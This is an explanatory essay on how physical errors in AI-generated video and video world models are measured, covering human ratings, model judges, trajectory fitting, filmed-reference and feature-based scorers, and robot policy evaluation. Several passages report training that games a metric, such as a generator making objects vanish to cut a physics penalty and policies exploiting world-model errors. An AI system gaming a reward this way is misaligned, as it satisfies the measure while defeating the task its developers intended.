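To see by how much, suppose that each clip has a true score, the average that an unlimited number of raters would give it. An actual rating is the true score plus some noise. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from the true scores. A perfect judge would return the true score every time, and its correlation with the actual ratings would be the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the ratings. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so

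highest possible correlation = √reliability

If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect judge can correlate with them at no more than about 0.77, so a judge that reached 0.70 would be close to the limit.

Averaging more raters raises the highest correlation a model judge can reach with them, because the raters' noise partly cancels out. The average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one rater. If *r* is one third, the highest possible correlation is 0.58 with one rater, 0.77 with three and 0.90 with nine.

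Noise in the human ratings alone probably can't explain the low correlations on VideoPhy-2. If 0.37 were the highest correlation any judge could reach, the reliability of the averaged ratings would be only 0.14, which is hard to reconcile with 75 to 80% agreement. By the same reasoning, the PhyGenBench annotators' combined scores probably had a reliability of at least about 0.66, because a judge reached a correlation of 0.81 with them.

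Reliability measures only consistency, so it looks excellent even if every rater overlooks the same slow fall.

### Should people be the standard?

*PHYPROBE* argues that human ratings are a poor standard because people notice only obvious errors, confuse bad physics with bad picture quality, and shift their scale as generators improve.

There is good evidence that people miss subtle errors, but it doesn't come from the three papers by Nightingale and colleagues that PHYPROBE cites. Those papers all concern still images, and cover manipulated photographs, errors in shadows and reflections, and AI-generated faces. The experiments on falls and collisions are more relevant.

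The evidence that picture quality affects physics ratings is mixed. Ying, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 interactive video world models in *WBENCH* and found that those with better rendering also tended to score better on physics. But those scores came from automatic metrics, and a well-trained model may simply be better at both. In VideoPhy-2, people's physics ratings correlated only weakly (0.09) with an automatic score for visual appeal. Raters were evidently not just rewarding attractive clips, but flicker or blurring could still have influenced them. The experiment with simulated water is clearer evidence that appearance can affect how people judge motion. A proper test would vary the physics while keeping picture quality fixed, and *PHYPROBE* notes that no benchmark with reliable human ratings does this.

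Raters may become stricter as generators improve, so a clip rated 4 in 2024 might get a 3 today. The three cited papers don't test this. Researchers could easily check by mixing some old clips into a new batch and comparing their new ratings with the original ones.

Despite these complaints, PHYPROBE describes human annotations as the most reliable ground truth available, and its scorer learns to approximate what people perceive. Bansal and colleagues explain why it is difficult to use simulations or real footage instead. To simulate a child kicking a ball against a wall, a program would need the exact position of the foot, the details of the kick and the air pressure in the ball. A recording of a real kick would not be a reliable reference either, because a generated ball could take a different path and still obey physics. A viewer can see that the foot went through the ball without a simulation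 or a recording.

People also do well when researchers know the right answer in advance. In *IntPhys 2*, the annotators' majority votes were nearly perfect. Several people answering a specific question seem to be the best available standard for plainly visible errors. PHYPROBE's objection about subtle errors is a reason not to use human raters for errors that are harder to see.

### Agreeing about errors that nobody noticed

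Suppose a test contains 1,000 clips, of which 500 are sound, 300 have visible errors, and 200 have only errors too small for people to notice, such as balls that fall slightly too slowly. Assume for simplicity that the raters flag all 300 clips with visible errors and no others. The table compares a judge that copies the raters with one that catches every error.

| | Judge that copies the raters | Judge that catches every error |
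|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters | 100% | 80% |
| Kappa | 1 | 0.60 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.65 |
| Faulty clips caught | 300 of 500 | 500 of 500 |

The better judge scores lower on every measure of agreement because the test counts its 200 extra detections as false alarms. A developer relying on these scores would pick the other judge, which misses 40% of the faulty clips.

Training on human ratings can create the same problem. If raters pass both a ball that falls at 9.3 m/s² and one that falls at 9.81, the judge receives the same label for both, which doesn't train it to tell them apart. If raters prefer the wrong motion, as viewers of the small bouncing disc did when they preferred gravity that was far too weak, the judge may learn that preference too.

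But a judge won't necessarily miss the same errors as its raters. People notice sub-threshold errors some of the time. If 10% of raters reject a correct fall and 20% reject a slightly slow one, a judge trained on thousands of ratings could learn from that difference to detect the error more consistently than any single rater. Weak generators may also make subtle and obvious errors in the same clips, which would give the judge other clues. Its agreement with raters can't show whether it has learned to detect subtle errors in either way.

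Errors that both human raters and a model judge miss matter more when developers use the judge to improve a generator. *WorldModelBench* (2025) describes a judge trained on human annotations, and reports that generators improved when they were trained further to maximize the judge's scores. This training should reduce the errors that people notice, but it doesn't reward fixing the ones they miss, so over time a larger share of the remaining errors could be invisible to both the raters and the judge. To test whether a judge catches those errors, researchers need clips with errors they have planted or measured themselves, so that the labels don't depend on anyone noticing them.

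## Measuring motion instead of watching it

A program that measures a clip can find an error that every rater missed. It can track objects and test their paths against a physical law, compare the clip with footage of the real event, or use a neural network to score how irregular the clip is. These methods require different information besides the clip, and some respond more to general oddness than to violations of physics.

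### Fitting a parabola to a fall

To measure gravity in a clip, a program first outlines the falling object in every frame and records the position of its centre in pixels. Researchers often use Segment Anything 2 (SAM 2), a model that outlines and follows objects, for this step. The program then finds the curve that passes closest to the recorded positions:

y = y₀ + v₀t + ½at²

Here y is the distance down the picture, y₀ and v₀ are the starting position and speed, and a is the acceleration. If the scale is known, a can be compared directly with 9.81 m/s².

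Take a 1 m drop at 24 frames per second, with 300 pixels to the metre. The fall lasts 0.45 seconds, so 11 frames show the ball before it lands. Earth's gravity then equals 5.11 pixels per frame squared. Suppose each recorded position is off by about 1 pixel, independently of the others. With N equally spaced frames, the standard error of the acceleration is

2 × √(180 / (N(N² − 1)(N² − 4)))

For 11 frames, the standard error is 0.068 pixels per frame squared, or 1.3% of the correct acceleration. A viewer would probably not notice a ball accelerating at 9.3 m/s², but that is about four standard errors below the correct value. A ball falling at 60% of Earth's gravity is about thirty standard errors below it.

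This precision depends on using the whole fall. Three neighbouring frames give an error of 48%, and the first six frames give 6.4%. Using every other frame of the whole fall gives 1.6%, so a low frame rate reduces precision much less than a short track does.

Tracking errors aren't always independent, though. If motion blur makes the outline lag further behind as the ball speeds up, averaging over more frames won't remove the error. The tracker can also lose the ball. Thozhiyoor and colleagues checked every result above 50 m/s² by hand and removed those where SAM 2 had failed.

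The scale is often the weakest part of the measurement. At 300 pixels to the metre, a tennis ball is about 20 pixels wide, so misjudging its width by one pixel changes the measured gravity by 5%. A basketball is about 72 pixels wide, and the same mistake changes the result by only 1.4%.

### Tests that need no scale

When the scale is unknown, weak gravity can look exactly like normal gravity in a larger scene, but some tests still work because the scale cancels out. If air resistance is negligible and the camera faces the motion squarely, a falling object must have a constant acceleration and a constant sideways speed. Two objects at the same distance from the camera must also have the same acceleration.

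The two-ball experiment by Thozhiyoor and colleagues is based on the last test. If one ball falls 1 m and the other 0.5 m, timing each landing to the nearest frame leaves an uncertainty of about 9% in the ratio of the squared times. Fitting a parabola to each fall and comparing the accelerations reduces the uncertainty to about 3%, under the same assumptions.

Checking energy adds nothing when the video shows only a falling ball and its scale is unknown. A ball that falls from rest at height h with any constant acceleration a has v² = 2a(h − y), where y is now its height above the ground. So ½v² + ay always equals ah, and energy seems to be conserved whatever the value of a. If the scale is known and the program uses 9.81 m/s² instead of the fitted value, a ball falling at 60% of Earth's gravity appears to lose 40% of its energy on the way down.

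Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tested whether generated falls are slow only because each model's videos play too slowly. They estimated one time correction for each model from 30 clips and applied it to 45 others. The average gravity in several models' clips moved closer to Earth's, but individual clips still varied widely. Stating the ball's height and diameter in the prompt didn't help significantly either.

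They then trained a small add-on for one generator on 100 correct falls. It raised the average gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², but individual results ranged from 1.24 to 16.64. An engineer who relies on single clips therefore has to measure each one, because the generator's average is a poor guide to any individual clip.

For collisions, the program compares velocities before and after contact. Suppose a ball moving at 10 pixels per frame hits a stationary ball of equal mass, and the program tracks both for six frames on either side of contact. With 1 pixel of noise, it can check each component of the total momentum to within about 4% of the incoming momentum. By comparison, about half the time, observers in O'Sullivan and colleagues' study accepted balls that left 50% too fast.

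The program can run a useful check even if it doesn't know the masses. Momentum requires

m₁Δ**v**₁ = −m₂Δ**v**₂

where Δ**v** is each ball's change in velocity. The two changes must point in exactly opposite directions, whatever the masses or the scale. This holds only if nothing else pushes on the balls at that moment and neither moves much towards or away from the camera.

### From one law to a set of experiments

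In *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned such checks into a test called Morpheus. They filmed about 130 experiments with falling objects, pendulums, springs, ramps and collisions, and gave generators the opening frame or frames of each. An automatic filter scores a generated clip zero if the object vanishes, multiplies or hardly moves. For the rest, Morpheus tracks the objects with SAM 2 and calculates two scores.

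The motion score comes from a small neural network that takes a time and returns a position. The researchers train it to match the track and obey the equation of motion together. If the tracked motion breaks the law, the network can't do both, and the mismatch lowers the score:

motion score = 1 − (mean squared mismatch / variance of the track)

The program replaces negative scores with zero. The score doesn't depend on how many pixels make a metre, because the network can fit the form of the law without that number.

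The conservation score measures how steady a quantity such as energy or momentum stays:

conservation score = 1 / (1 + standard deviation / mean)

Fluctuations of 10% give a score of 0.91. For larger fluctuations, the program uses the standard deviation without dividing it by the mean, so the score depends on the units of measurement. The program also keeps only the best-scoring quarter of each track. This avoids penalizing a real bounce for the noisy frames around the impact, but a ball that falls correctly and then swerves could still score well.

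Real recordings scored at least 0.90 for conservation. The best overall score for a generator was 0.66, from a version of Wan 2.1 that received both the first and last frames. The best generator that received only the first frame scored 0.50. On the same videos, VideoPhy-2's model judge separated real from generated much less clearly, passing 23.6% of the real recordings and 13.9% of the generated clips.

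Three people also rated 42 of the generated clips for plausibility. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the motion score. The correlation with the conservation score was −0.16, which is not significantly different from zero. Tragoudaras and colleagues conclude that people notice implausible motion but not violations of conservation laws. That fits the collision experiments, but the lack of correlation could also be because the conservation score is too lenient to separate good clips from bad. Real footage scores high, so the conservation score rarely raises false alarms, but it could still miss violations.

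The filter makes mistakes too. Among 65 clips, it removed only 9 of the 20 people would have discarded, and it also removed 3 of the 45 they would have kept.

Scoring a clip with Morpheus requires knowing which experiment it shows, because different equations govern a pendulum and a rolling can. It doesn't require a matching video. Morpheus leaves out fluids because their motion is hard to quantify from video. A splash has no single centre to track, and a flat picture doesn't show its volume.

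### When the measurement becomes the target

A measurement can also serve as a reward in training. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *What about gravity in video generation?* with a method called NewtonRewards. They used *optical flow*, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves between frames, and penalized the generator whenever this quantity differed from zero:

φₜ₊₁ − 2φₜ + φₜ₋₁

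Here φₜ is the flow at frame t. Speeds of 5, 10 and 15 pixels per frame give 15 − 20 + 5 = 0, so the measure doesn't penalize constant acceleration. But speeds of 3, 6 and 9 also give zero, as does a constant speed of 0, so it doesn't penalize a ball that falls at 60% of Earth's gravity or one that never moves.

When Le and colleagues trained a generator with this penalty alone, objects disappeared. The formula may encourage this because it compares the same pixel in successive frames. Even a ball that falls correctly gets some penalty as it enters and leaves each pixel, while an empty scene gets none.

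The version with vanishing objects also had the lowest acceleration error, 24% lower than before this training, compared with 8% lower for the full method. A developer who looked only at acceleration error would have chosen the worse generator.

The full method adds a second reward, for matching the appearance of a simulated video of the same event. This kept objects in the picture, and the error in their position fell by 12% instead of 4%. The gains also held for faster throws and steeper ramps than those in the training clips. However, the second reward requires a simulated reference for every training clip. Le and colleagues also tested only falls, throws and sliding on ramps, all with a fixed camera.

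### Comparing with a filmed outcome

If someone has filmed the real event, a program can compare the generated clip with the footage without knowing any physical law. The best-known test of this kind is Physics-IQ, described in detail in *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026). Physics-IQ covers 66 events, including 15 with fluids, each filmed in two takes from three angles. A generator receives either the first three seconds of footage or only the last frame of those three seconds, and must produce the next five seconds.

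The program marks the pixels that change over time in the real and generated clips. It then measures how well the two sets of marked pixels overlap:

overlap = shared area / total area covered by either

One version of this score ignores when the movement happened, another compares the clips frame by frame, and a third accounts for how much movement occurred in each place. The program combines these with a direct comparison of pixel values and scales the result so that a second real take would score 100%.

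A basketball falling at 60% of Earth's gravity follows the correct path, so it would do well on the version that ignores timing. In the frame-by-frame comparison, it would stop overlapping the correct ball after about a third of a second. A ball falling at 9.3 m/s² would still overlap the correct one by 57% when the correct one landed after a 1 m drop.

*Physics-IQ Verified*, a 2026 follow-up, says that simulated tests miss the lighting, apparatus effects and recording artifacts of real experiments. Tests that use filmed references include these, but they penalize any outcome that differs from the recording, even a physically correct one.

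To measure this problem, Tragoudaras and colleagues compared pairs of real recordings from their own experiments. The frame-by-frame overlap averaged only 0.010 for thrown objects and 0.021 for collisions. This comparison is harsher than Physics-IQ's because the starting conditions differed slightly between recordings. Still, a single frame doesn't show how fast a thrown ball is moving, so a generator given only that frame could score just as badly even if its throw obeyed the laws of physics.

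This method can include fluids because it doesn't need to track an object. However, it can't distinguish a splash that broke a physical law from one that merely fell differently. It also needs a recording of the real event, which engineers won't have if they are using a simulator to avoid running the experiment.

### Irregularity in a network's features

A program can avoid both laws and recordings by measuring how smoothly a video changes in the internal numbers of a neural network. Internò and colleagues took four networks that had learned only from still images and turned each frame into a list of numbers, **f**ₜ. They call the resulting method GEOPHYS. It starts with the step from one frame to the next, **d**ₜ = **f**ₜ₊₁ − **f**ₜ, and offers five signals:

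| Signal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Speed variation | standard deviation of \|**d**ₜ\| |
| Curvature | mean of the turning angle θₜ = arccos(**d**ₜ · **d**ₜ₊₁ / (\|**d**ₜ\| \|**d**ₜ₊₁\|)) |
| Angle variation | standard deviation of θₜ |
| Acceleration | mean of \|**d**ₜ₊₁ − **d**ₜ\|² |
| Prediction residual | mean of \|**f**ₜ₊₁ − **f̂**ₜ₊₁\|, where **f̂**ₜ₊₁ is a linear prediction from earlier frames |

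"Speed" and "acceleration" here describe how the network's numbers change, not how any object moves. A larger value means a less regular video. Each network uses the signal that worked best for it on a separate set of clips.

The main test, LikePhys, has 650 pairs of computer-made videos across 12 kinds of scene. Each pair shows the same scene with and without a violation, and the program labels the video with the larger signal as the faulty one. Each of the four networks was right on 78 to 81% of pairs. A majority vote reached 90.9%, and a rule that follows the most confident network reached 98.3%. On the matched scenes of IntPhys 2, single networks were right 59 to 62% of the time, the majority vote 77.5%, and the most-confident rule 93.3%.

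The last figure is surprisingly high. For the most confident of four networks to be right 93% of the time, each would have to recognize its own quarter of the violations almost perfectly and guess at the rest (¼ × 0.93 + ¾ × 0.5 ≈ 0.61). That is possible, but counting a pair as solved whenever any network was right would give a similarly high score, and that rule requires knowing the answers. An overall score also can't be higher than all of its parts, yet the paper's breakdown by difficulty gives combined scores of 85 to 92%.

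An overseer usually has one clip instead of a matched pair. With a single cut-off for all clips, the most-confident rule had an AUC of 0.90 on LikePhys and 0.82 on IntPhys 2. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, catching 95% of faulty clips at an AUC of 0.82 would mean rejecting about 64% of sound ones.

### Physics or general oddness?

GEOPHYS contains no physical law, and Internò and colleagues don't claim that the networks represent physics. In some of the detailed results, irregularity was a poor indicator of physical error. One network, DINOv3, was right on only 38% of the pairs with a dropped ball, so it more often rated the correct fall as less regular.

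Results for fluids depended heavily on the network. DINOv3 was right on 97% of pairs with a running faucet, but VOneNet was right on only 19%. The majority vote was right on 86 to 99% of pairs across the three fluid scenes. These violations came from a simulator, so the scores don't show how well the method would catch the subtler mistakes in a generated splash.

In another experiment, objects passed behind a screen. Compared with the possible version, the features of one network changed more from frame to frame when an extra object came out and less when an object went missing. The signal apparently depends on how many objects are visible, so a vanished object can make a clip look more regular.

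The method also cannot distinguish a video from the same video played backwards. Playing it backwards reverses every step but leaves the step lengths and the angles between steps unchanged, so all the signals the four networks use stay the same. A video of water gathering back into a glass would therefore get the same score as a video of the water spilling out.

### A scorer trained on human ratings

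The scorer from *PHYPROBE* uses labelled examples to learn which features matter. It passes 48 frames covering three seconds through a large vision network, the Perception Encoder, which stays unchanged during training. It then calculates each feature's mean, standard deviation and maximum over time. A much smaller network turns these statistics into a score from 0 for a physically consistent clip to 1 for a severe violation.

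Only the small network learns, from about 371,000 pairs of clips and three kinds of training penalty:

- The ranking loss is −log(1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))), where s₁ is the score of the clip labelled worse and s₂ the score of the other. It falls as the worse clip's score rises above the other's.
- The regression loss penalizes differences from the ratings people gave. Large differences count in proportion to their size rather than its square, which limits the effect of a bad rating.
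- The anchoring loss is the squared distance from 0 for real clips and from 1 for clearly impossible ones. It keeps the scores on a common scale.

The table shows how often several scorers put two clips in the right order. Guessing would give 50%.

| Scorer | *ImplausiBench*, real vs generated | PhyDetEx, real vs generated | VideoPhy-2, both generated | VideoFeedback2, both generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
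| PHYPROBE | 98.0% | 98.9% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| PHYPROBE without anchoring | 84.9% | 68.7% | 64.4% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.2% | 86.2% | 70.5% | 73.7% |
| PHYPROBE's training on V-JEPA 2 features | 81.4% | 70.7% | 60.2% | 76.3% |
| V-JEPA 2 prediction error | 33.3% | 49.0% | 46.3% | 45.5% |

PHYPROBE is nearly perfect when it compares a real clip with a generated one, but much weaker when both are generated. Anchoring, which gives every real clip a target of 0, explains much of this difference. Without it, accuracy on PhyDetEx falls by 30 percentage points, while accuracy on VideoFeedback2 and agreement with human ratings both improve. Anchoring therefore probably teaches the scorer to recognize camera footage as well as plausible physics.

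The scorer also predicts which videos people prefer overall. On one test it was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a scorer built to predict preference. According to the paper, this is because physical errors often accompany poor picture quality. The score is therefore useful for ranking clips but is weak evidence that any particular clip breaks a physical law.

Some of its accuracy also depends on having trained on similar clips. The VideoFeedback2 test uses the same prompts and generators as that project's training clips. When the researchers left those clips out of training, accuracy on the test fell from 75.2% to 58.0%.

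Unlike Physics-IQ, PHYPROBE needs only one clip. But its training labels contain little information about small errors. A clip that people rated 5 out of 5 gets a target of 0, and a clip rated 4 gets 0.5, so no human rating corresponds to a target in between. According to the paper, scores in this range have not been validated. The scorer can also miss very brief violations and give high scores to unusual but real motion.

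The method may also miss frames that are in the wrong order, because it summarizes each clip with a mean, a standard deviation and a maximum, none of which depend on frame order. Unless the large network itself carries information from one frame to the next, a shuffled or reversed clip would get the same score as the original. The paper reports no separate results for fluids.

### Prediction error

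V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. To score a clip, a program has the model predict the features of later frames and measures how far the predictions are from the actual features. An impossible event should be harder to predict, so it should produce a larger difference.

In the *PHYPROBE* comparisons, V-JEPA 2's raw prediction error did no better than guessing. On *ImplausiBench*, where each generated clip starts from the same frame as a real one, the error was lower for the real clip in only a third of the pairs, perhaps because more happens in real footage. V-JEPA 2's features do contain useful information that the raw error doesn't isolate, since PHYPROBE's training raised the accuracy to 81% with the same network.

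Prediction error is more useful for choosing among several versions of the same event. Internò and colleagues had a large generator, MAGI-1, produce 16 continuations of each Physics-IQ clip and used different scorers to pick one. Without selection, the Physics-IQ score was 50.0%. Selecting by V-JEPA 2's prediction error raised it to 62.3%, and selecting by GEOPHYS raised it to 64.5%. Choosing with knowledge of the real footage gave 72.9%. Prediction error may work better here because the continuations all show the same scene, so differences between scenes, such as how busy they are, don't affect the comparison.

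The GEOPHYS paper reports similar gains for three other generators, but those results are hard to trust. To three decimal places, all three generators have the same overlap score without selection and the same improved score after selection by GEOPHYS, which is very unlikely for different generators.

Both methods also favoured clips with less movement. On a standard measure of how much clips move, the average fell from 0.096 without selection to 0.040 with either method. Internò and colleagues take this as a sign that GEOPHYS removes spurious motion, and it probably does remove some. But the clips that best matched the real footage averaged 0.066, so both methods may also have rejected movement that should have been there. The difference between 0.040 and 0.066 could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.018. A developer who selects clips this way should still check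 how much they move, because a generator can avoid many physical errors by producing clips in which nothing happens.

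## Checking video world models whose errors cannot be seen

Engineers use video world models to predict what would happen in a real place. A clip can look faultless and still show the wrong outcome, so how closely they need to check it, and for which errors, depends on how they will use it.

### What video world models are for

One major use of video world models is testing robot *policies*, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. The world model starts from a picture of the scene. The policy issues a command, the world model generates the next few frames, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next command. This repeats until the time limit. A person or a model judge then decides whether the robot completed the task.

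Generating robot attempts with a video world model instead of running them on real robots can save a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 2,500 attempts on real robots took 100 hours of human work. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generated 4,186 attempts by eight policies with about 100 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

Engineers also use generated clips as training data, and some let a policy practise inside the world model. To plan, a robot generates the likely results of several actions and carries out the most promising one. The October 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a driving simulation in which a model called OmniDreams generates what a car's sensors would pick up, while a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, handles the traffic and the physics. This should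 prevent many motion errors, because the video model doesn't decide where the cars go.

Reka's *WorldModelGym* points out that planning and training with a world model rest on the assumption that the same actions lead to the same range of results in the model as in reality. Developers rarely test this directly and more often check whether the generated clips look plausible.

### A plausible fall and a missed catch

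Suppose an engineer uses generated video to time a gripper that should catch an object 0.5 m into its fall. If objects in the video fall with 60% of Earth's gravity, the generated object takes 0.41 seconds to fall that far. A real object falls 0.83 m in that time, so the gripper closes 33 cm above it.

If the video shows a fraction *r* of Earth's gravity, an object in it takes √(2*h*/*rg*) to fall a distance *h*. A real object falls *h*/*r* in the same time, so the gripper misses by *h*(1/*r* − 1).

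| Gravity in the video | Real fall when the gripper closes | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of Earth's | 83 cm | 33 cm |
| 86% | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| 92% | 54 cm | 4 cm |
| 98% | 51 cm | 1 cm |

People often accept falls under even weaker gravity than in the top row. The middle rows show the smallest error a viewer could probably detect with a correct clip playing alongside. A gripper that can tolerate a miss of 1 cm needs the model's gravity to be right to within about 2%, an error far too small for anyone to see.

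Plausibility can also be too strict a standard. A cup that changes colour in the background is physically impossible but doesn't affect the catch. The slow fall would be harmless to a robot that only picks up stationary objects. A plausibility rating doesn't depend on the robot's task, so it can't show whether an error matters for that task.

### One picture, two correct outcomes

Hidden properties cause a different problem, because a clip can be right for one scene and wrong for another that looks the same. Milkey and colleagues built *PhysicsLENS* to test this with matched prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same opening frame and task, such as pouring tea. One described the scene as it looked, and the other stated a hidden property, such as that the tea is as thick as molasses.

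Of the 30 hidden-property prompts, ten were about the thickness of a liquid, eight about the condition of a surface to be wiped, seven about the elasticity of a soft object, and five about the weight of something to be pushed. The generators received the stated property but not the expected outcome.

The table breaks down the 47 clips that raters found plausible, 34 of which ignored the stated property:

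| Generator | Clips rated plausible | Of those, ignored the property |
|---|---|---|
| MAGI | 21 | 21 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 13 | 5 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 8 | 6 |
| Wan 2.2 | 5 | 2 |

MAGI's result is hard to interpret because its robot completed only 2 of the 30 tasks, and the rating form had no option for clips in which nothing happened that would show the property. A low score could therefore mean that the box moved as if it were light, or that the robot never pushed it. The results for the other three generators mostly avoid this ambiguity, and half of their plausible clips still ignored the property.

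The matched prompts also show that plausibility ratings give little warning. Clips with a hidden property scored 0.28 points lower on the four-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.085). The clip with the hidden property scored lower in 40 pairs, higher in 26 and the same in the rest.

Inspecting the clip alone can't reveal this kind of error. If a generator ignores the description and produces the same pour for both prompts, a person who sees only the clip has to give the same verdict both times, so one verdict will be wrong. The same is true of a model judge or a program that measures the flow.

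The missing fact has to come from outside the clip, and even then a model judge may not use it well. Milkey and colleagues told ten vision-language models the stated property and the outcome to expect. The models' average AUC for recognizing whether a clip followed the property was 0.57, where chance is 0.5. Adding motion measurements raised it to 0.70, but scoring every clip by its generator's average gave 0.68, so most of the gain may come from recognizing which generator made each clip.

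Matched prompts could also help engineers check a model when they don't know the right outcome. If the tea pours identically whether the prompt calls it thin or thick, at least one of the clips is wrong. Generated clips vary at random, so this would take several clips per prompt. The comparison would show whether the generator responds to the property at all, but not whether it responds by the right amount. If the property itself is unknown, such as the weight of a closed box, someone still has to measure it physically.

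### Success in the model and success on the robot

Researchers can compare how often a policy succeeds in the world model with how often it succeeds in reality, instead of judging the video. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) made an early attempt in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, with the world model now called WorldGym. They used a conventional simulator, LIBERO, in place of reality and had GPT-4o judge whether each generated attempt succeeded. They tested the policy OpenVLA, which had produced some of the world model's training clips, and then added random noise to its commands.

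| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four groups of tasks | 67% | 42% |
| With slight noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With heavy noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model preserves the ranking of policies, but this holds only among the three noisy versions, not when the original is included. With slight noise, the policy failed nine times out of ten in LIBERO, yet in the world model it did about as well as the original, or better. The 50% has a standard error of 15 points, so the two may be equal. An engineer choosing between them based on the world model could easily have picked the noisy one.

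The researchers suggest that the world model tends to generate successes when the commands are unfamiliar. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* describes a related weakness, that current designs struggle to capture the effects of actions even when their training data include many failures. A reviewer would have trouble noticing this because the clip may show a possible grasp whose only flaw is that the robot's commands would not have produced it.

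Later results are much better. The final version of *WorldGym*, by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, started from real robots' opening frames and found that success in the model correlated strongly with real success. A summary of the paper gives the correlation as 0.78. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports 0.95 for the company's own world model, with people grading 1,450 simulated attempts. Jeon and colleagues reached 0.989 with GPT-4o as the judge.

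The last two figures each come from only eight policies, so a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.99. For 0.989, the range is about 0.94 to nearly 1, which is still strong.

Even a very high correlation doesn't show that the success rates are right. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks easier than they were on the real robot. According to the October survey, agreement also depends on which policies are tested, because a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model.

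Jeon and colleagues also edited their opening frames to look like spacecraft interiors, underwater stations, mines and other extreme places. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard, which came from running the robots only in ordinary places. Changing the scenery therefore hardly changed the ranking, but this test can't show whether the ranking would hold in an orbiting spacecraft, where objects float.

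### Does better-looking video predict better?

Ma and colleagues have the most data on this question, and their results seem at first to favour judging by eye. They collected 324,000 short generated segments from the competition entries of more than 100 teams and chained them into complete attempts, each paired with a real one. People scored each attempt from 0 to 3. An attempt scored 2 or 3 if it ended as the real one did and 0 or 1 if it didn't, with the higher score in each case for cleaner video. A score of 1 therefore meant that the video looked good but had the wrong outcome.

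Automatic measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with these scores. Some of that correlation is built in, because cleaner video directly raises the scores. The correlation also compares whole world models, and a team that trains a better model probably improves both the picture and the predictions. Visual fidelity is useful for choosing a model but won't identify which of its clips are wrong.

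Other measures of quality were misleading. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45, since a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. A general-purpose vision-language model's ratings of contact, friction and inertia had a correlation of −0.11, which made them useless.

Ma and colleagues then trained a judge on the human scores. It matched the human score exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos, which the researchers call near-perfect agreement. But they describe its input as the generated video and the task, without the real recording. The generated video can't show how the real attempt ended, so the judge presumably relies partly on picture quality and on how often each task succeeds. If so, it may do much worse with a new policy or a new task.

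Visual error can also be a poor measure of how much a change improves a world model. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, changed how their model compresses frames so that the next frame would be easier to predict. In difficult conditions, such as long clips, visual errors fell by 15 to 24%. The correlation between the model's evaluations of policies and real-world tests rose by as much as 0.45.

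### Running the generated motion

Another way to check a clip is to have a robot do what it shows. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) does this in simulation. Given a starting picture and a task, a generator produces a video of a human hand or a robot arm doing the task. For hands, a program estimates the positions of the fingers and converts them into positions for a gripper. For robot arms, a neural network infers how the joints moved between successive frames. A simulated robot then carries out the motion.

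The table gives success rates for Wan 2.6, the strongest general-purpose generator tested, and for a version of Nvidia's Cosmos with extra training on 50 real examples of each task.

| Task | Wan 2.6, human hand | Wan 2.6, robot arm | Cosmos with extra training, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a button | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Put an object on a plate | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 80% | 0% | 20% |

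Each model was tested on ten starting arrangements per task, so gaps of 20 points could be due to chance. The difference between hands and robot arms is larger and is consistent with training on online video, which contains far more hands than robots.

With the same clips, all the generators scored close to the maximum on PAI-Bench, a common test of whether video looks plausible. One clip shows how a video can look plausible and still fail. The fingers touch an object without closing around it, and the object rises with the hand. A viewer could mistake this for a grasp, but the simulated gripper did not pick up the object. Some generated robot arms also seemed to reach their target only because they had changed shape on the way.

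Faults in the conversion explain few of these failures. When the researchers ran the same procedure on videos of successful real attempts, the simulated robot succeeded on about 96% of the robot-arm videos and 97% of the hand videos. When they replayed 140 real robot attempts in the simulator, it reproduced every outcome. The converter may do worse on generated videos in which the arm bends, but those videos would be a poor source of commands anyway.

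However, the simulator uses its own values for weight and friction. If those are wrong for the real object, a motion could succeed in the simulator and fail on the robot.

### Where imperfect video was still useful

WorldGym has visible faults. In the early version, an orange vanished and other objects turned into something else. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) still used it to train robot policies by trial and error, with a vision-language model judging the attempts, and then tested the policies on real robot arms. Their paper, *World-Gymnast*, reports that these policies succeeded up to 18 times as often as policies trained only to imitate examples, and up to twice as often as policies trained in a conventional simulator.

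Those are best cases. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so an 18-fold gain is possible only if the comparison policy succeeded at most 5.6% of the time. The result still shows that a policy can learn something real from a world model that sometimes breaks physics.

It probably worked because many errors don't favour any one behaviour. If an orange vanishes at random, it spoils some good attempts and some bad ones, and training averages over both. An error that rewards bad behaviour is more dangerous. In a world model where touching an object is enough to lift it, a policy would learn to touch objects without gripping them, and more training would reinforce this behaviour.

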